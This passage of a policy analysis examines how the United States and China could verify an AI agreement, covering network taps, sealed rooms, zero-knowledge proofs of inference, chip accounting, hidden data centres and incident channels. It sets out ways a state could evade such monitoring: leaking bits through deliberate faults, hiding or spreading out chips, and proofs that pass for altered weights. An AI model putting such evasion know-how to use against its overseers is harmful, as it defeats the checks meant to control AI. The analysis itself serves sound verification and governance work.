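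*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes network taps, but its taps would save random samples of the data. According to the paper, tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult, and taps at the level of a server or above are more realistic. Choosing where to put them is hardest for training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers on its own, so a tap at its edge records the important traffic. A large training run needs constant, extremely fast communication between many such groups, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or sample the internal links. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at those speeds. For a run across several data centres, Cankaya suggests treating each as a separate unit and sampling the links between them so that the prover cannot predict which link the verifier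 will check.

None of this helps with a data centre the verifier does not know about, which Cankaya leaves as a separate and largely political problem.

### Deliberate faults, guards and cost

Because nothing leaves the sealed room without agreement, a malicious computer can disagree on purpose and use the missing verdict as a signal to its owner. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults. A fault could reveal more if the computer chose which check to spoil. Picking one of 10,000 daily checks conveys about 13 bits, so four such faults could reveal the location of a secret site if the sampled data contained it. Releasing verdicts only in large batches would reduce the leak.

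The design also depends heavily on guards, who would have to monitor continuously who entered the building, which equipment they touched and whether anyone had moved a cable. The verifier's sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but could send out only an alarm. Inspectors would work in teams with members from different backgrounds, who would monitor one another. The draft leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, which matters because a power cable is itself a possible side channel. Splitters also don't prevent an inspector from noticing the building's weak points.

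Cankaya wants a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, and nobody has costed the full system. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that the traffic crossing a group's edge is at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic, a ratio that still needs measuring. The effect on ordinary work could matter more than the price of the equipment. If monitoring slowed that work, companies would have a legitimate reason to move it to unmonitored machines, making it harder to spot companies that moved work for other reasons.

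### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs. The prover would show mathematically that a committed model produced a recorded answer, and none of the verifier's devices would handle the weights or the customer's data.

To make such a proof, the prover rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. It then convinces the verifier that these values satisfy the equations, without revealing the values. Much of an AI model's calculation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can test a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short exchanges. In each exchange, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must reply with an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A prover that started with a false total would almost certainly fail. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 exchanges,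 so the verifier does little work, but the prover still has to work through all the terms.

This is why proofs are quick to check and slow to make. The prover must account for every intermediate value, often using numbers about 256 bits long, whereas a GPU normally uses 8 or 16. Xia and colleagues collected published costs and measured several systems themselves. The table combines some of their figures with one from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a trained model performs on inputs that an auditor picks. The hardware and settings differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems.

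| What the proof covers | Parameters | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a model with 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning with 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself |
| An audit of a trained model with 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Text from a model by the company Attestable's method | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

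Attestable's figure would be a large improvement. But *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the consultancy noze, notes that the figure comes from an early benchmark on a single text, and that by 12 August Attestable had not said which proof system it used. A rival state could not rely on a proof without being able to examine its method.

Older estimates can make proofs look less practical than they are. *DiFR* cites a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, but that calculation assumes a separate proof for every token. Proving the finished text in a single pass reduces the time to minutes.

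Checking only a sample of requests reduces the burden further. According to MIRI's paper, 100 of the fleet's 200,000 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day at 803 seconds per proof. A day without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of the recorded requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take only ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. Similarly, *zkLLMPoT* reports that proving time rose 8.3-fold as model size rose 104-fold. But both sets of measurements stop at 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. If proving time grew in proportion to size, 11,000 proofs a day for the larger model would take about 10,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of the fleet, rather than the 1,000 implied by Cankaya's estimate.

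The proofs also have gaps. They use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly, and Cankaya considers running the program that imitates GPUs inside a proof an open problem. Xia and colleagues warn that someone could choose a large model's weights so that it did only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. They also found that, in one public version of a proving program, a proof still passed after they had altered the model's weights. That flaw was in the code rather than the mathematics, but a treaty would depend on both. Proving that each job was lawful would also require running the screening software inside a proof.

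Faster methods offer less protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The method's proofs rely on weaker assumptions about how models behave, and they reveal some of the weights and intermediate values. That might suit a company checking its cloud provider, but a state guarding its best model could not let a rival collect thousands of these proofs.

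### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Hashes, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical, so better software will not fix them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which the institute designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by mid-2027. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

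Cankaya's plan for a sealed room would probably survive. It mainly needs a hash function, and the draft points to existing hardware designs for one called SHA-3. NIST's post-quantum standards use functions from the SHA-3 family, so a serious flaw in those functions would probably have affected the standards too. The taps would also sign their hashes. Many of today's signature methods could be among the broken ones, but engineers could choose a post-quantum method before building anything.

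Zero-knowledge proofs are more exposed. Most of the public systems that can handle large language models use elliptic curves, which also protect much of the internet's traffic. If the weaknesses affect those curves, a prover might be able to produce a convincing proof of a false claim. Some systems use hashes instead, but Xia and colleagues found none that could run a large language model from start to finish. When they compared the two approaches on a single block of a model, the hash-based proof was about seven times larger, but the prover needed a third less time and the verifier 60 percent less. The overhead of switching therefore looks manageable, although the two versions also used different number systems, which may account for some of the speedup.

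Newer cryptography can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK is not one of the NIST standards that the December statement describes as unaffected.

The secrecy gives rivals a reason to distrust each other's proposals. Two American companies and the US government know which algorithms are weak, and as far as the public knows, China does not. Chinese officials would have to ask whether Washington could already break part of any verification scheme it proposed. American officials would likewise worry about weaknesses that Chinese laboratories might have found and kept secret. Each government could choose one hash function and have the taps apply both, so that a prover would have to break both to substitute false records. That would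 protect the verifier from forgery, but the prover would still have to make sure that neither function leaked anything about its data.

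## Verifying a whole national AI programme

Taps and sealed rooms would cover only the data centres that a government had declared. A rival would also want to know whether there were others, and even a perfect record from one building would not show that. Most plans for checking a whole country therefore start with chips, because they come from a small number of factories and inspectors can count them.

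### Counting the chips

Each government would first declare every AI chip in the country, with its serial number and location. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, so inspectors would compare the declaration with other records. The number of chips in a country should equal the number its factories have made, plus imports, minus exports and scrapped chips. If inspectors found fewer at the declared sites, the government would have to explain where the rest were.

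New chips are the easier part of a national programme to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors could already follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, because so few firms are involved. Besides TSMC and ASML, the bottlenecks include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. This approach suits Nvidia's supply chain better than Huawei's, since China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its own chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is most of the problem under zero trust.

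Chips already in use are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent to specific buildings. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) American export records don't show where these chips went, so American officials could not use the records to tell a complete Chinese declaration from one that left out 20,000 chips.

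If 1 percent of a country's chips wore out every year, a cheating government could also report that many working chips as destroyed and move them to a secret site. To guard against this, inspectors would need to see the dead chips.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar task in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency compared the uranium that South Africa declared with old operating records from its enrichment plant, and found no sign that anything was missing. But South Africa gave the inspectors those records because it wanted them to believe it, and a government with something to hide would cooperate less.

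### Looking for undeclared sites

States can also check on each other's AI programmes with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which work without the other side's help. Arms controllers call these "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates them from methods that need the suspected state's permission and from methods that depend on rules about hardware. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing, which they could do without waiting for an agreement.

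Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. It would probably need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

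The 10-megawatt line comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. None of the owners were trying to hide their sites. A determined state might hide a data centre by putting its chips inside a factory that already had cooling towers.

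Electricity records could help investigators find AI data centres, because AI chips draw a lot of power day and night, while most businesses use less when they close. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and many factories also draw a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government could also see the records only with the power company's cooperation or by stealing them.

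Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because some rental deals are secret.

A secret site needs engineers, electricians, guards and suppliers, who might know about it. Inspectors could interview some of them separately and compare their accounts. An agreement could also protect whistleblowers. It would have to make it legal to report violations, because a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret data centre today might be charged with espionage. It would probably also need to offer whistleblowers' families a way out of the country.

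How well insider reporting works depends on people's fear and loyalty. If 200 people know about a site and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. If fear of the government cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. A project that used AI systems for most of its work would also have fewer people who could report it.

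### Access in place of better technology

The main proposals use mostly the same methods. They differ more in what they would limit and in how much access they would require while engineers develop better equipment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, treats access for inspectors as a substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Chips that can prove their location may need stronger security first, but inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras right away. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements even on very short notice if they accepted this much intrusion. Most less intrusive methods need years of research.

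Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The number that can go unexplained depends on the limit on training compute. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, a reasonable figure for training, does about 1.4 × 10^18 calculations an hour. A data centre with 100,000 of them has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator would have to account for about 99 percent of those hours to rule out a secret training run of 10^24 calculations, but only about 90 percent to rule out a run ten times larger.

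A government may insist on leaving its military data centres out of the register. If the exemption were unlimited, it could train models secretly in those centres and would not need to hide a separate building. The two sides could cap the number of exempt chips, but a cap low enough to prevent a training run of 10^24 calculations in a year would allow only about 80 H100s. A cap set to prevent a run of 10^27 would allow about 80,000.

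Scher and Thiergart favour a method that might suit military sites better. Engineers would arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the slow connections would make a large training run across many groups inefficient. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The owners of a military facility might well refuse even this, because it would reveal the facility's size and layout.

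### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, divides the task in two. The verifier has to check that the declared work was what the prover claimed, and that no undeclared work took place at known or hidden sites. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, so that if one fails, another can still succeed.

| Layer | What it adds | How it could fail |
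|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A detailed log of each chip's work | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A check on chips whose own logs nobody trusts | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Evidence of work missing from the register | Nobody can yet predict reliably how much power a given job should use |
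| Whistleblowers | Reports of hidden sites and false records | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from people who would not come forward | They may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no consent | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. According to Baker and colleagues, the other three will probably be possible to evade until researchers make much more progress. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well the human layers would work.

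The layers are also less independent than the table suggests. Suppose satellites, chip records and informants each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. But a government that builds underground, uses smuggled chips and keeps the staff on a military base may defeat all three at once. If it does so half the time, the chance of detection is at most 50 percent, however many layers there are.

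Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 H100s running for three months would do about 1.5 × 10^25 calculations. An agreement with a much lower limit would need to detect smaller projects than these layers are meant to catch.

### The Oxford plan

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres without losing much efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

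Like MIRI's design, their plan would use special hardware in each data centre to record commitments to its calculations. The later checks would happen in a separate data centre that both governments had verified, instead of a sealed room in the prover's building. A single neutral centre would be easier for both governments to guard together, but the prover would have to send its secrets there, which would make the centre an attractive target for foreign spies.

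Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. The charity OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that two organisations can run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. They used commercial security features, which Harack doubts would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

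Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre calculations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. The restrictions might last for decades.

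Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, informants and intelligence. But ideas are hard to monitor because they need no building or power supply, and watching people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

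The MIRI team says its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, whereas the Oxford team gives a timeline of five years. Much of the difference comes from what each plan would ask governments to accept. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and keep chips switched off if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing. The Oxford plan is for governments that want to keep their work secret and their data centres running. MIRI may be right about what is technically possible, but a government that fears sabotage is unlikely to give a rival's inspectors physical access to its chips.

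A leading country may also see nothing to gain from a pause. Asked whether the United States would consider one if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know", according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. He was worried that China would carry on. MIRI's authors share part of this concern, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Good verification could reassure Vance about China. But MIRI's authors justify a halt by pointing to the risk of human extinction, which they consider unacceptable even at 10 percent. A president who thought that risk was close to zero would see a halt as giving up a lead for nothing, even if inspectors could prove that China had stopped too.

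### A hidden site with 1 percent of China's chips

Suppose China agreed to a limit on training but kept 1 percent of its AI chips at a secret site. Even ambitious plans would leave about that share of chips untracked. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the scheme would track 98.5 percent of chips, leaving 1.5 percent untracked.

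Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, so the total is about 2 million. One percent of that is 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 8 × 10^18 calculations a second at 40 percent of top speed.

| Training run | Calculations | Time at the hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in MIRI's draft | 10^24 | 35 hours |
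| Meta's largest Llama 3 model (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 55 days |
| Limit in two other proposals | 10^27 | 4 years |

Whether the hidden site is dangerous depends on the limit. It could exceed MIRI's limit in a weekend but would take years to exceed the looser one. If the agreement allowed large legal projects, the site would also be slow compared with them. A run that took a tenth of China's chips three months would take the hidden site two and a half years.

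Better algorithms would close some of that gap. If training efficiency doubled every year, a run that would take four years today would take six months if it started three years later. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but would then have to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail for this reason before factory tracking or the monitoring of declared chips does.

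If the site's owners had stolen an advanced model, they could run it without needing to train anything. At the rate in MIRI's fleet example, 20,000 GPUs could answer about 1.7 billion requests a day.

#### What might reveal it

Chip records would probably not expose the site unless the missing chips came from a tracked factory. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 65 times as many as the site contains. If the parties tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow unnoticed, and the site would gradually fall behind.

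Its power use looks more promising. Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, so the hidden site would need about 24 megawatts. That is well above the size at which Clymer's program found every data centre. But newer chips use less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI expects Omaha to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in 2028. An equally efficient hidden site would need only about 9 megawatts, just below the size at which the program found them all.

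Satellite images could also make inspections more useful. An agreement might allow each side 20 "challenge inspections" a year, which are visits at short notice to places it finds suspicious. If a secret site could be in any of 1,000 buildings and inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 2 percent chance of visiting it. If images and intelligence cut the list to 50 buildings that still included the site, the chance would be 40 percent.

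Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to a published estimate for a site of this size. They conclude that sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 "cannot be ruled out". They give no probability, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

The United States could cheat in the same way. If The Economist's rough estimate is right that China has one-seventh as much computing power as the United States, 1 percent of America's chips would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement that tolerated the same percentage of missing chips on each side would let the United States hide seven times as much computing power as China. China would probably ask for a limit based on the same number of missing chips instead.

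#### Spreading the chips out

The owners could also divide the chips among many buildings and connect them over the internet. Under MIRI's original definition, 1,250 groups of 16 H100s could each have stayed below the registration threshold, though using them together would still have been illegal.

Slow connections used to make it impractical to train one large model across separate groups of machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes almost 11 minutes to send at 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which MIRI treats separate machines as one cluster, but in ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds. Newer methods let each group train separately for much longer before sending a compressed update.

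MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such networks and concludes that the draft had left a loophole. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per unregistered cluster. In the simulation, this limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a leading model and made the evader use five times as many locations. MIRI expects that an operation of that size would need tens of thousands of locations, and that one of the technicians maintaining them would probably reveal it.

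That is plausible for a leading model. The 20,000 chips in this example would need far fewer locations, and each would look much like an ordinary office server room. Spreading the chips out would make satellites nearly useless and leave the verifier relying on chip records, informants and intercepted messages.

### From fears to claims

Inspectors can test a specific claim, such as "every chip is at a declared site", but not a general assurance that a country means no harm. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn an agreement's aims into checkable claims. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps and jointly verified data centres under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues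 say the methods vary in maturity and still need testing, and that researchers should involve governments and industry. The twelve authors include American, Chinese and European researchers. The paper commits neither government to anything, but Chinese officials may find a list of options with Chinese co-authors easier to discuss than an American draft treaty.

The table applies the same idea to five fears that run through the relationship between the United States and China.

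| Fear | Claim that would answer it | Best method | Maturity | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run at a known site | The register covers all the chips' work | Taps and reruns, with resident inspectors until these are ready | Inspectors could start now, but the full technical system may take about five years | The verdicts, and whatever inspectors notice |
| Hidden site (only partly answered) | Every AI chip is at a declared site | Factory records, satellites, challenge inspections and informants | Usable now for large sites, weak below about 10 megawatts or against good concealment | The size and location of the chip stock |
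| Stolen weights (no scheme answers this) | The rival has no copy of the model | Comparing models at declared sites, and guarding the originals | Partly tested, but useless at hidden sites | Which models the rival runs |
| Planned sabotage (no scheme answers this) | The rival has no plan or hidden access for an attack | Intelligence and searches of one's own networks | In use, but cannot prove that there is no plan | Possibly the sources of the intelligence |
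| Corrupted equipment (only partly answered) | The equipment has no hidden functions | Examining random samples, and open designs for simple devices | Good for older chips, poor for the most advanced | The design of the equipment |

Verifiers would struggle to rule out that a country holds stolen model weights. They could compare models at declared data centres with a fingerprint of the stolen one, but further training would change the weights, and a thief could keep an unused copy on a few disks in a safe. Preventing theft is more realistic than detecting it afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire that leaves a data centre, and a gateway that removes hidden signals, to stop the data centre from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. Similar equipment could help an owner protect its weights from thieves, and no government would need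 its rival's permission to install it.

Counting every chip in China would not show whether Chinese hackers still had access to an American power grid. The same is true of American chips and Chinese networks. An attack on a data centre may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and no proposal to track AI chips would cover those.

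## Promises not to interfere, and channels for incidents

The United States and China could address the fear of attack directly by promising not to sabotage each other's AI programmes. Neither would have to slow its development or admit inspectors, but the promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on training.

### Why a promise not to sabotage is hard to check

A verifier checks a limit on training by inspecting the data centres of the country that accepted the limit. Evidence that a country had broken a promise not to commit sabotage would instead be in the victim's data centres.

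The victim of sabotage may not recognise it. Iranian engineers blamed their own equipment for the damage Stuxnet was doing. A company that does recognise sabotage may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and a government may do so because its proof would expose an intelligence source. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, it published so little evidence that many independent specialists doubted the claim. The New York Times reported a month later that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which explained the government's confidence but also gave North Korea reason to look for the intruders.

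These difficulties compound. Suppose a victim notices half of all attacks, can trace 40 percent of those, and publishes its evidence for half of those it traces. A saboteur then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 percent chance of public exposure, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter an attack. If the victim instead retaliates for every attack it traces without publishing evidence, the chance of punishment rises to 20 percent, but other countries cannot tell the retaliation from an unprovoked attack.

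### Three earlier promises

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other national technical means that the other used to check compliance. Each also promised not to obstruct this monitoring by deliberate concealment. A joint commission heard complaints in private.

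Soviet officials complained about the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. In 1975, intense infrared light from Soviet territory reached American early-warning satellites, and press reports suggested that the Soviets were trying to blind the satellites with lasers. American analysts concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines.

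The 1972 promise not to interfere with monitoring lasted because both sides wanted to keep watching, and either could have retaliated against the other's satellites. Later treaties, up to New START, repeated it. An AI agreement could use similar wording to protect satellites, network taps, seals and cameras. This would probably be the easiest kind of non-interference promise to adopt, since a monitor that stops working at least raises an alarm. But the 1972 clauses protected only the means of checking on missiles, not the missiles. They also covered only monitoring consistent with international law, so they are a poor precedent for letting spies hack into a laboratory to see what it is training.

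India and Pakistan came closer to a ban on sabotage. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each country promised not to take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but provides for no inspections. Since 1992 the two governments have exchanged the coordinates of their sites every 1 January, and the 35th exchange took place in 2026. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

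India and Pakistan have continued the exchanges through several military crises, including the fighting of May 2025, when rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Nobody could settle a rumour about a hacked training run that way, because hacking leaves no radiation to detect. Both countries also had other strong reasons for restraint. Either could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, and fallout could have crossed the border, a risk that a state disabling a rival's data centre would not face.

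A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. This matters little for the largest sites, which satellites can find anyway, but a list could reveal small or secret ones. The two governments might exchange coordinates only for sites above about 10 megawatts, and leave out details of power lines and cooling. If the promise covered every data centre, listed or not, as the Indian-Pakistani one covers every nuclear installation, a government could keep a site secret and still have it protected.

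Alternatively, each government could give the other a cryptographic commitment to every entry in its list of sites, with random data mixed in so that nobody could guess the coordinates. After an attack, the victim could reveal the entry to prove that it had declared the site beforehand. This would help settle disputes, but a rival cannot avoid hitting a site it does not know about. Neither government is likely to promise to spare data centres that support the other's forces in a war, so a realistic promise might apply only in peacetime.

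In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. They also set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers on cybercrime.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and that year's American indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain part of it. CrowdStrike, another security company, detected attempts against American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. In November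 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was well outside the agreement's terms, and a month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing trade secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The agreement may have contributed to two or three quieter years, but it did not end the theft.

FireEye could publish its figures without exposing an American spy, because it collected them largely by protecting customers' networks. AI developers and cloud companies could publish similar figures on sabotage, although they would have commercial reasons to exaggerate or stay silent. The commercial test in the 2015 promise would not work well for AI, because a thief could say that stolen model weights were for the armed forces even though the same file would be just as useful to a company. A ban on sabotage would not need that test, but investigators would have to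 establish that the damage was deliberate.

### Fault, accident or attack

Large training runs fail so often that most failures must be accidental. Suppose one failure in 400 is sabotage, and that an unexplained login shortly beforehand turns up in half of all sabotage cases and in 1 percent of accidental failures. If investigators find such a login, the chance of sabotage rises to about 11 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to about 86 percent.

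But an attacker can plant false clues. In 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program containing traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers found that the traces were forged, and the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Even when investigators find the right person, they may not know whether a government gave the order.

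A mismatch in a verification record is just as ambiguous. A rerun of an AI job might fail to match because a software update changed the rounding, or because the prover was hiding work. A third country might have altered the records to wreck the agreement, or the verifier might have damaged its own tap to create a pretext. Having each government keep a copy of the hash helps narrow down the cause. If both governments hold the same hash but the stored traffic doesn't match it, the problem is probably in the traffic. If the two copies of the hash differ, one government's copy is wrong.

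An error can be dangerous before anyone has investigated it. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) cites anonymous CNN sources who said that the American military nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of an AI system's mistake. The headline may overstate the danger, but if American forces had boarded the vessel, the United States would have had difficulty explaining it afterwards as a software fault.

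### From a phone call to a finding

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomatic messages were. Soviet diplomats in Washington had been sending theirs by telegraph messenger, according to Lawfare. The United States and China agreed on a link between their presidents in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, according to War on the Rocks.

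These links have often failed when they were needed. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the think tank IAPS note that American calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan. Calls on the defence link need 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh propose a separate AI channel between civilian agencies, with technical experts at both ends and routine exchanges to keep it working. They suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, for the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for the Chinese side.

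Their channel would be voluntary and would not deal with blame. That makes it easier to accept, but leaves disputes about sabotage unresolved. Godek and Elmgren propose a broader arrangement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. If a formal finding were added, a procedure could work as follows, with illustrative time limits.

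| Stage | What the two sides do | What they try to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, within hours | Report the time, the networks affected and whether the activity has stopped | Whether there is immediate danger |
| Technical exchange, within days | Compare relevant logs and preserve the rest | Whether a fault could explain the event |
| Joint examination, within weeks | Let specialists from both countries study preserved evidence in a controlled room | How it happened and whether anyone intended it |
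| Finding, within months | Publish a joint conclusion, or two separate ones, with degrees of confidence | Who is responsible and what they owe |

Most incidents should end at one of the early stages. Each government could still stop an attack in progress, but would agree not to retaliate until the technical exchange was over. The people who handle the emergency calls should not also make the finding, because an engineer who expects every remark to become evidence of guilt will say very little.

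The parties would also have to agree on what to report. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a test that grades harm on a five-level scale. An incident below the threshold can still justify an alert if countries need to act together to contain it. A near miss can also justify one if it exposes a weakness other developers may share. Reporting near misses would give the two sides practice, but governments may not want to tell a rival about unfixed weaknesses.

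The United States and China can investigate an air accident together, but their work may not lead to a public finding. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators took part in the inquiry and specialists in Washington helped to recover data from the plane's flight recorders. The Wall Street Journal later reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane deliberately. Three years after the crash, China had not published a final report.

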